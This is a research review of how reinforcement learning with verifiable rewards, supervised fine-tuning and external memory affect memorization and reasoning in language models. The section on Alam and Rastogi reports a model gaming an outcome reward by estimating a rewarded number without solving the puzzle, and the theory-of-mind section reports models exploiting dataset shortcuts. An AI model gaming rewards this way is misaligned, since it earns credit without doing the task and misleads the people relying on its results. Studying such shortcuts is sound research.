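Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. A memorized final answer would then be wrong, so the model must have been applying a method. But they give no accuracy figures for this observation, and it covers only one model on common benchmarks. Other models lost accuracy on altered Putnam problems in tests by Gulati and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues.

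When Shao and colleagues retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped writing code. They suspect it had seen many similar problems with Python solutions in pretraining. The original wording apparently triggered a learned procedure, which worked on numbers the model had not seen. By the definition used here, this counts as reasoning, even though the model chose its method because it had seen similar wording. The ability is also more fragile than a high benchmark score suggests, since the same mathematics in other words may not trigger it.

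Reported gains may also shrink for reasons other than leaks. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested well-known models with the same number of attempts, the same answer checker and the same version of each test. Their results on AIME 2024 differed from the published ones by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.14 points for Polaris-7B. They attribute such gaps partly to differences in how papers average many attempts and partly to changes in prompts and test versions.

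Tu and colleagues also found that a model can appear to know more because it declines fewer questions. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through much more reinforcement learning, left 81 unanswered. R1's accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was modest. On the questions that both models attempted, R1 was still more accurate, at 34.6% against 27.5%, so part of the gain was real. They conclude that RLVR works but that researchers should treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until they have checked for leaks and matched the test conditions.

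### Correct answers without visible steps

A model may be able to solve an easy problem without writing out any working, because a neural network does a great deal of computation before it produces each token. Researchers call this latent reasoning. An immediate right answer therefore does not prove that the model recalled it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They let each model write a full chain of thought, cut the chain off at various points, and made the model answer immediately. The tests used grade-school word problems and AIME problems in 11 languages.

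On the grade-school problems in English, French and Chinese, the largest model got about 20% right before it had written any steps. Accuracy rose as Liu and colleagues revealed more of the chain, and many of the new correct answers came before the answer had appeared in the visible text. They combined these two facts into a score that is high when a model is often right before it has written the answer down. The smallest model's score in English was 0.38 on the grade-school problems and 0.03 on the AIME.

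Recall could also explain some of these results. The models derive from Qwen2.5, and the grade-school problems are translations from GSM8K, which Qwen2.5-Math's developers used in training. Scores were much lower in Swahili than in English, but this fits both recall and silent computation, because a model that understands Swahili poorly would be worse both at solving a problem silently and at recognizing one it had seen in English. Liu and colleagues found some memorization, but they conclude that silent computation remains evident in widely used languages and increases with model size.

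An immediate correct answer is therefore weak evidence of recall on an easy problem and stronger evidence on a hard one. This allows another explanation for Yan and colleagues' perplexity result, since a correct answer could become more probable directly after a question if the model got better at computing it without writing out the steps. For the same reason, Yue and colleagues' filter could not separate memorized problems from easy ones.

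Researchers can help separate silent computation from recall by changing a problem's numbers, as in the 2³⁶ version of the 2²⁴ problem, and requiring an immediate answer. Across many such pairs, how often models give the original answer to the changed problem would measure recall more directly than a general drop in accuracy.

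## What reinforcement learning strengthens when recall and reasoning both earn reward

Outsiders can only guess what Qwen2.5 memorized, so each test for recall in it allows another explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts themselves. They then know what a model has stored and which questions it can answer only by using that knowledge in a new way.

### Questions about invented people

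In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of fictional people using 39 relations, such as spouse, boss and pet. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of the facts, so that it stored them in its weights, and supplied others only in the prompt. Their combined questions require both kinds of fact. For example, to give the occupation of the business partner of a publication's chief editor, the model has to find the editor's name in the prompt and recall the rest.

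Each question follows a path, or chain, of two to five relations, such as "business partner, then occupation". The easiest test questions used paths from the training questions but involved other people. Others used new paths made of familiar relations. The hardest included a relation that appeared in no training question, although the model had the facts it needed.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 180,000 questions that required combining stored facts with information in the prompt, the model scored 90% on seen paths but only 18% on unseen relations. Another copy was trained on the two skills separately, with some questions answerable from stored facts alone and others from the prompt alone. It scored 35% and 24% on the combined questions, and reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then raised these scores to 73% and 51%.

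Cheng and colleagues write that a model fine-tuned on combined questions "gains almost nothing" from reinforcement learning, but their figures show a larger gain than that phrase suggests. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning in a separate set of runs, so the starting scores differ from those above.

| Model | SFT on | Seen paths | New paths | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
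| Qwen2.5-1.5B | combined questions | 72% → 79% | 60% → 67% | 26% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | separate skills | 27% → 82% | 27% → 67% | 22% → 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | combined questions | 51% → 84% | 41% → 72% | 10% → 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | separate skills | 15% → 75% | 20% → 59% | 21% → 37% |

After SFT on combined questions, Llama gained more than 30 points on seen and new paths and ended with higher scores than the version trained on the skills separately. Training on separate skills had a clear advantage only on unseen relations. For Qwen, that advantage remained when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds (an average of 49% against 32%).

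When Qwen had practiced the skills separately during SFT, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed well ahead of the version from before reinforcement learning, even with up to 512 attempts per question. When SFT had used combined questions, the earlier version caught up after about 32 attempts. As in Qu's experiments, what the model learned first determined whether reinforcement learning looked like re-weighting or like a new ability.

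### Memorized patterns and stored facts

These results give some support to the practice claim, that problems already solved by recall give no signal for improving reasoning. Here the model recalls a solution pattern, since the test questions are about different people. A model that has memorized the pattern for "business partner, then occupation" can fill in the names and earn the reward, so the reward does little to teach it to follow an arbitrary relation. The model that had memorized such patterns gained only 7 points in accuracy on unseen relations, compared with 28 for the model trained on the skills separately.

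The results do not support the same claim about stored facts. The model that gained more had practiced on 88,000 questions that it could answer only from memory. When Cheng and colleagues continued its SFT until it had nearly memorized the training data, reinforcement learning still worked about as well as from an earlier checkpoint. Reinforcement learning also changed where the model failed. Before training with it, 86% of the model's first errors involved facts in the prompt, and they came early in the chain. Afterwards, 70% involved stored facts, usually near the end. The model had learned to connect the two kinds of facts, and it now failed mainly because it could not recall enough.

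Even for solution patterns, the evidence is mixed. Some copies of the model received SFT on only 10% or 20% of the combined questions. They began reinforcement learning with about the same accuracy as the model trained on separate skills, so they should have produced a useful mix of right and wrong answers, but they still gained very little. Groups in which every answer is correct therefore can't fully explain the small gains.

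Another copy, which received SFT on all three kinds of question and no reinforcement learning, scored 80% on seen paths and 43% on unseen relations. This model had also learned the combined patterns, and they did not prevent it from handling unseen relations. The model trained only on combined questions may therefore have done badly because it lacked the separate skills, not because memorized patterns got in the way. Running reinforcement learning on the model trained on all three kinds would help separate these explanations.

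### Rewarding recall alone

Recall alone was never enough to answer Cheng and colleagues' combined questions. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, factual questions that need only one stored fact. They told models to answer without any written reasoning and trained them with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training, so a model could not improve by learning the test answers.

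Reinforcement learning raised factual accuracy by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 30% to 46%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not help Llama on this test. Reinforcement learning did not help on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which all three models started at about 5% or less.

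The gains came mostly from facts that the models already stored but rarely produced. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among test questions that a model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6–13% of those with none. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones. Training therefore mostly re-weighted answers the models could already produce. The results show that outcome rewards can strengthen recall in general, including recall of facts that never came up in training.

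The researchers then trained models on equal-sized subsets of the questions. Questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 tries made up about 18% of the training set, and training on these alone produced 83% of the gain from the full set. Training only on questions with 3 to 64 correct answers produced 70% of the gain, and training only on those with at least 65 produced 31%. The contributions overlap, so these percentages can't be read as each group's share of the gain when a model trains on the full set.

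A model can learn from questions it got wrong in every sampled attempt, because the correct answer may still appear during training. A fact that comes up once in 500 attempts has a 77% chance of not appearing in 128. If training then makes 16 attempts at the question on each of 20 passes (invented figures), the correct answer has about a 47% chance of appearing at least once, and the reward can make it more likely. If recall is the skill being practiced, the practice claim would predict the weak result for the easiest questions.

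This confirms part of the reward claim, since reinforcement learning strengthens recall when recall earns the reward. But recall was the only method available to the models, because each question required one fact and the instructions ruled out reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method reinforcement learning would strengthen on problems a model could solve by either recall or reasoning, or whether better recall of facts would make a model reason less on mathematics.

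It does suggest a change to the earlier two-route model, in which a language model either recalls or reasons, and recall grows if the memorized share of problems exceeds b/a. That model kept a, the success rate of recall, fixed. If training raises a from 50% to 75% while b, the success rate of reasoning, stays at 30%, the threshold falls from 60% to 40%. Recall could then start to earn more reward than reasoning partway through training.

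### Where "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from

The popular slogan that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes memorization and reinforcement learning avoids it comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule.

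All models began with some SFT. The researchers then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation.

| Task with changed rules | Start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

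The damage from SFT is much more striking than the benefit from reinforcement learning, particularly in navigation. In the card game, reinforcement learning added 3.5 points with text and 3 with images, and the gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after a checker's feedback. With only one round of checking, accuracy under the new rules rose by 0.48 points.

In training, a model could earn the reward by reading the rule in the prompt or by always treating a jack as 10. Both work equally well as long as the rule never changes. In the two-route model, a equals b and the habit works on every problem (c = 1), so the gradient is zero. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't favor the fixed habit, and a model that already reads the rule can keep doing so while its arithmetic improves. SFT on a single rule differs because it trains the model to reproduce solutions in which a jack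 is always 10.

The same reasoning predicts that reinforcement learning won't remove the habit once SFT has established it. Chu and colleagues found this when they started from a heavily fine-tuned checkpoint. The model kept applying the old rule, and reinforcement learning did not restore its performance on the new one. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning recovered abilities lost during SFT, but only when it started from a limited range of checkpoints. It interprets the apparent generalization as recovery of those abilities and does not regard reinforcement learning as a general source of new ones.

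Some SFT was still necessary in Chu and colleagues' card game. Without it, the base model gave long, rambling answers that the checker could not extract a result from, and every reinforcement-learning run failed. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that SFT helps later reinforcement learning mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when the base model is strong.

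### Later challenges to the slogan

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instructions, since these never varied in training. They tested this by giving the models new instructions but scoring the answers by the old rules. In Sokoban, the models did nearly as well as on the original task, which showed that they could still solve the puzzles but were not following the new instructions.

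When Lin and colleagues varied the rules during SFT, for example by replacing "up" and "down" with random words defined in the prompt, the models handled new instructions well. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with harder puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that comparisons with reinforcement learning often give SFT much less data. Reinforcement learning typically samples eight answers per problem, while SFT uses one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem did worse, but SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, came close. Adding about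 98,000 incorrect solutions brought SFT level with reinforcement learning, perhaps because many of them contained useful steps.

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rarer solution methods. But some scores may reflect answer format more than reasoning. The base model got 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give on a test with up to ten options per question. One SFT version scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it didn't present its answers in the expected format.

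The two challenges also rely on reinforcement learning more than their conclusions might suggest. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the solutions came from a model trained in the same way. These results are good evidence that a model can learn general methods by imitation, but weaker evidence that developers could skip reinforcement learning, because it helped produce the solutions that were imitated.

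Short training runs can also make SFT look worse than it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that accuracy on other subjects first fell and then recovered as training on long worked solutions continued. Together, these studies suggest that memorization comes less from SFT itself than from what the training examples allow a model to ignore. If so, reinforcement learning should also produce shallow habits when the training problems allow them.

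### Shortcuts that outcome rewards can't detect

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, tested this with two puzzles that a computer can generate and solve. In one, the model picks the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. In the other, it finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, this is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. Each puzzle had only one best solution, and the model had to give both the solution and its length. The researchers could then reward the length alone and check separately whether the model had found the right items.

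Rewarding only the final number improved Qwen2.5-7B's performance on both parts of the scheduling task. Before training, at least one of 256 attempts gave exactly the right schedule on 14% of the problems. After training, this rose to 64%.

On the number lists, the model got better at giving the length but not at finding the subsequence. Within a few updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only an answer. When Alam and Rastogi added a small reward for showing its work, the model kept writing, and nearly every answer contained Python code, but it did not step through the code to get the result. When they rewarded the exact subsequence instead, the model's most common solution was right on about 40% of the problems, up from about 8%. The model could therefore learn to find the subsequence on many problems, but it had found an easier way to earn the reward for length.

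Alam and Rastogi also trained a separate statistical model to predict Qwen's answers from simple features of each list, such as how often the numbers rise. It explained at least 74% of the variation in the answers after reinforcement learning and none before. They take this as a sign that Qwen had learned to estimate the length from such features. But the features included the results of simple approximate algorithms for the same puzzle, so they would probably predict correct answers well too. The gap between Qwen's accuracy on lengths and its accuracy on subsequences is better evidence of a shortcut.

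Such estimates are not recall, because the puzzles were randomly generated and the model had no stored answers. But they show the same weakness in the reward, because a rough estimate of a small whole number is often right.

### Shortcuts in the training problems

Shortcuts can also come from the way people write a dataset. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined eight datasets that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A typical question asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. In four of the eight, simple rules were enough to answer most of the questions. One such rule, for the Hi-ToM dataset, was to answer with where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. This rule scored 95% overall and 99% on the most deeply nested questions.

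The team trained models on ExploreToM, another of the four, using SFT, reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning with direct answers. They then tested the models on Hi-ToM.

| 7-billion-parameter model | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| SFT | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, direct answers | 96.1% | 34.0% |

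All three methods made the model almost perfect on the training collection but worse than before on the other collection. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Asking for written reasoning made almost no difference to this decline. A language model judge rated the trained models' reasoning below the untrained model's.

Reinforcement learning on OpenToM, a collection in which the team found no shortcuts, had the opposite effect. It raised accuracy from 67.5% to 70.4% on a new collection, ToMATO, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. SFT on the same questions lowered accuracy on ToMATO to 56.8% and raised it only to 63.5% on ExploreToM. So reinforcement learning generalized better than SFT, but only when the training problems required reasoning.

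One weakness is that Hi-ToM has a strong shortcut of its own, so accuracy there could have fallen partly because the model stopped using that shortcut, rather than because it reasoned less well. The low ratings for its reasoning make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The experiment also doesn't directly test the effect of pretraining, since the models presumably learned the shortcuts from the training questions.

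### How the results compare with the two-route model

The theory-of-mind results are close to what the two-route model predicts when a single choice of route applies to all problems. The shortcut earned reward on nearly every training question, and did so more often than the language model's original reasoning. Training strengthened the shortcut, and training accuracy looked excellent while accuracy on a different set of questions fell. That accuracy fell by about a fifth, rather than to zero as in the toy example, so the shortcut either did not fully carry over to those questions or still gave some right answers.

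Cheng and colleagues' results fit less well. Their model had already learned the patterns for most of the questions used in reinforcement learning, and using those patterns earned plenty of reward. If a single choice between recall and reasoning had governed every answer, the model should have relied on the patterns more and done worse on unseen relations. Instead, its accuracy on unseen relations rose from 26% to 33%, and Llama's rose from 10% to 17%. The reward claim therefore seems to hold for some shortcuts but not for every memorized pattern. One possible reason is that following a memorized path still involves looking up facts and connecting them, which is useful practice for other paths, whereas applying a rule about who left the room gives the model no practice in reasoning about beliefs.

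In the two-route model, the share of problems solvable by recall determines the outcome, but none of these experiments varies that share alone. Zhong and colleagues' comparison of datasets comes closest, but the datasets also differ in style and difficulty. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning on clean problems with training on a mixture that apparently also includes leaked ones. However, it studies how well tests can detect contamination, and two mixtures are too few to locate a threshold.

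A direct test could use invented problems like those of Cheng and colleagues, or the string functions that Yuan and colleagues taught their model. Researchers would have a model memorize full solutions to none of the training problems, then to 10%, 20% and so on, and run the same reinforcement learning each time. If the model makes a single choice between recall and reasoning for all problems, then with the success rates of the earlier example, accuracy on new problems should start to fall once the memorized share passes about a third. If it chooses separately for each problem, accuracy should not fall at any share.

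## Whether stored facts and reasoning compete inside the network

Even if outcome rewards never favored recall, stored facts could still harm reasoning by taking up parameters or circuits that reasoning could use. Evidence for this claim has to show that capacity is scarce, for example that a model reasons better when it has less to store or can store the same facts using less capacity. Showing that a model stores facts in one place and reasons in another is not enough, because two functions can use different weights without either limiting the other.

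### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by compression. A text that a model gives high probability takes fewer bits to encode with the model's help, and the number of bits saved measures how much information the model holds about the text. To exclude general patterns, they trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits that no rule could predict.

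The number of stored bits rose with the amount of data and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. They also depend on the setup. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for its small models, which were trained on random labels.

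These rates let us estimate how much of a model a set of facts would fill. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) extracted 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject and a relation to a value, such as "Napoleon" and "birthplace" to "Ajaccio". If storing each value takes 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million possibilities, the facts need about 1.09 billion bits.

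| Model size (parameters) | Share filled at 3.6 bits per parameter | At 2 bits | At 0.78 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million | 79% | 143% | 366% |
| 1 billion | 30% | 55% | 140% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 7% | 18% |
| 70 billion | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2% |

Wikipedia's facts could therefore take up much of a model the size of Karpathy's billion-parameter core, but very little of a large one. This estimate is rough because the web contains many more facts than Wikipedia, but related facts take up less space than unrelated ones. For example, a person's nationality can often be inferred from their birthplace.

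Leaked test answers take up almost none of a model's capacity. In an invented example, if a model needs one extra bit per token to memorize 500 competition solutions of 300 tokens each, they take up 150,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is the capacity of about 42,000 parameters, in a model that may have 7 billion. So contamination can distort rewards, as described in the reward claim, even if the capacity claim is false.

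Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. While a model had room for its whole training set, it memorized individual passages, and its predictions on new text did not improve. Once the data exceeded its capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. This may be because a model without room for every passage has to store what passages have in common.

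This counts against the simplest version of the capacity claim, since running out of room pushed these models toward general patterns. But a model can save space this way only where the data have something in common, and one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Large models are also well past the point where they run out of room. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and Meta trained it on roughly 7 terabytes of text. Space is scarce even in large models, but we can't tell from this whether facts take space from reasoning.

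### Removing the weights used for recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to find the weights that a model uses mainly to recite memorized text (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). They measured loss curvature, which is how sharply the prediction loss rises when the weights change in a given direction.

For a single memorized passage, the loss curves sharply in some directions, because a small change to the relevant weights ruins the recitation. Averaged over many texts, the loss is flatter in those directions than in directions that affect every text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing one component of the weights adds 10 to the loss on one passage out of 10,000 and nothing on the others, while changing another adds 0.1 on every text. The average increases are 0.001 and 0.1, so the first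 component looks much flatter. Removing the flattest components should therefore remove mostly memorized text.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each weight matrix W, record the activity a that enters it and the gradient g at its output, which measures how a small change in the output would affect the loss.
2. Average these into two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. An approximation called K-FAC combines them to estimate the curvature.
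3. Split W into components. Each component pairs an eigenvector uᵢ of G with an eigenvector vⱼ of A. Its estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ, and the amount of it in W is uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Rank the components by curvature, keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

They applied this edit to the feed-forward parts of layers 23 to 25, out of 32, in OLMo 2 7B. These layers are somewhat later in the network than the ones Yan and colleagues tied to leaked answers in Qwen2.5. The edit cut the share of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations, which the team had not used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

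| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic declined even more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160. It then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on the rarer kinds. It fell by 78% on questions about companies' chief executives but hardly changed on questions about countries' largest cities.

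Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had memorized sums or used precise calculation mechanisms that most texts do not need, because either would look flat on average. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, compares the model's arithmetic to people using memorized multiplication tables. It also cites Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core, which these results support only in part. Logic survived the loss of most memorized text, but arithmetic, which many RLVR problems require, did not.

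The edit shows that recitation and logic depend on partly different weights. It gives little evidence that they compete, since logic scores improved by at most 6%. Retraining the edited model would test for competition by showing whether reasoning could use the freed components.

An experiment with images comes closer to showing harm from memorization. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of an image classifier's training images, so it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. It classified 69% of new images correctly, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on the original labels. When they applied the edit, accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72% (the starting figure differed slightly in this test). This improvement came without retraining, so the memorized labels had been interfering with the general method, not just taking up capacity. But most of these labels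 were false and contradicted what the classifier was supposed to learn, whereas true facts need not conflict with reasoning.

### A single direction between recall and reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at a model's internal activity instead of its weights. They recorded the activity at the last token of each question, averaged it over questions that require reasoning, and subtracted the average over questions that require memory. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activity. They did this for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families.

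The researchers had GPT-4o rate each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for how much reasoning it required. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction correlated with these ratings at 0.84. Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

They then pushed the activity along the direction while the models answered, toward reasoning for reasoning questions and toward memory for factual ones. Llama's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 33.4% to 35.6% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The effect varied widely between models. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 9B gained 15.5 points and Mistral 7B 0.9.

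Pushing the models toward memory lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. A slight push raised GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suspect the models recalled some leaked GSM8K answers.

If the direction works as proposed, it resembles the choice of route in the two-route model. Pushing a model toward recall can make it reason less on a particular question, even if it has ample capacity to store both facts and methods. This would be a conflict over how to answer, which is closer to the reward claim than to the capacity claim.

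The direction may also partly reflect something simpler than reasoning, such as vocabulary or subject matter. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 200 mathematical and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%.

Nabi also examined a public version of the model trained with GRPO on GSM8K. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. Its average cosine similarity to the original was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. This could be a problem for training methods that steer by a direction measured once at the start. The result covers one small model, and Nabi did not test whether changing activity along either direction would change the answers.

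### What reinforcement learning strengthens inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found little sign that successful reinforcement learning suppresses or replaces much of what the base model contained. One might expect such changes if stored facts were blocking reasoning. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematical data, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning. They then compared the models using a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of several models with one shared list of features, which are recurring patterns of activity.

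Supervised fine-tuning created many new features and weakened many of the base model's existing ones. Reinforcement learning mostly kept the base model's features and changed how strongly the model used them. Models trained with reinforcement learning also did better on several tests outside mathematics. For example, Qwen3-4B's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 78.5% to 89.5%.

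To explain this transfer, Shi and colleagues took questions from five science and commonsense tests that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the trained model on all five tests. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14–46% of the selected questions. Amplifying them in the base models, without further training, let those models answer 13–56% correctly.

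Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. This fits the re-weighting view and suggests that the models did not need to lose facts to improve. But the size of the effect is hard to judge because the base models had failed all the selected questions, so changing an answer could only help. On a question with four options, switching from a wrong answer to a random other option succeeds a third of the time. Qwen3-4B's base version also scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give with five options, so some of the features may control how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

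### Giving facts a separate store

A more direct test of the capacity claim is to store a model's facts outside the network and then measure its reasoning. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues put their 54.6 million Wikipedia facts in a database. During pretraining, each model learned to write a query whenever it needed one of these facts. The returned value appeared in the text, but the researchers excluded it from the loss, so training did not push the model to memorize it. They compared each model with an ordinary one of the same size, trained on the same articles.

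The database made the models much more accurate about facts. In biographies written by a 382-million-parameter model, the share of correct statements rose from 14.0% to 31.9%. But on five tests of general language understanding, the models with a database did about as well as the ordinary ones. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the facts would have filled about four fifths of the 382-million-parameter model, so under the capacity claim one might expect a clear improvement on those tests.

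This is only modest evidence against the claim, because the ordinary model had probably not learned most of the facts, so moving them to a database would have freed little space. In addition, the tests checked for damage to general language ability, and models this small may be too weak to show gains on harder reasoning.

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, kept rare knowledge in a large bank of extra parameters and loaded only the part relevant to each text. With about 10% more parameters loaded from the bank, a 160-million-parameter model improved from 34.1% to 40.3% on tests of specific knowledge. They left improvements in reasoning to future work, so the results do not test the capacity claim. The results do show competition in the other direction, since updates from unrelated text tend to erase rare facts in an ordinary model.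 Adding the bank raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned elements from 17% to 83%.

The best comparison so far comes from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University. They gave a model a large lookup table called Engram, whose contents the model learns during pretraining. At two layers, the model uses the last two or three tokens as a key to fetch stored vectors. A gate then reduces the vectors' influence if they do not fit the context.

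They added the table to a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts, and uses only a few for each token. To make room for the table's 5.7 billion parameters, they cut the experts in each layer from 72 to 55. The versions with and without the table each had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third version had a larger table and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

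| Test | No table | Table, same total size | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

With the total size held constant, the table improved reasoning more than it improved these two measures of factual recall. This is the best available evidence for some form of the capacity claim. However, the model with the table also recalled slightly more facts, so the result suggests that a more efficient way of storing and finding knowledge helps. It does not support Karpathy's suggestion that removing knowledge would help.

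Cheng, Tian and colleagues think the table mainly saves processing steps. An ordinary model first interprets the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" as the country Wales, then as a title, and only around the sixth layer as a particular person. A table can supply this kind of information at once. They found that activity at layer 5 of the model with the table most closely resembled activity at about layer 12 of the model without it. Without the table, the early layers were apparently used to recognize familiar phrases, which left fewer layers for everything else. This supports the part of the capacity claim about circuits more than the part about storage space.

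In smaller models, they varied how the parameters not used on each token were split between the table and the experts. Prediction was best when the table got 20–25% of them. At about 60%, the models did no better than without a table. So memory and computation compete for a fixed number of parameters, and a model can have too little of either. But the best split doesn't show how facts and reasoning in particular trade off, because prediction depends on both.

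The table may also have helped reasoning by making the model a better predictor overall. To check this, the researchers stopped pretraining the model with the table early, when its loss matched that of the finished model without one. Both models then had the same extra training on long documents. The model with the table was still better at tracking the values of variables through a long text, scoring 87.2% against 77.0%. So better prediction doesn't explain the whole advantage, at least on this task.

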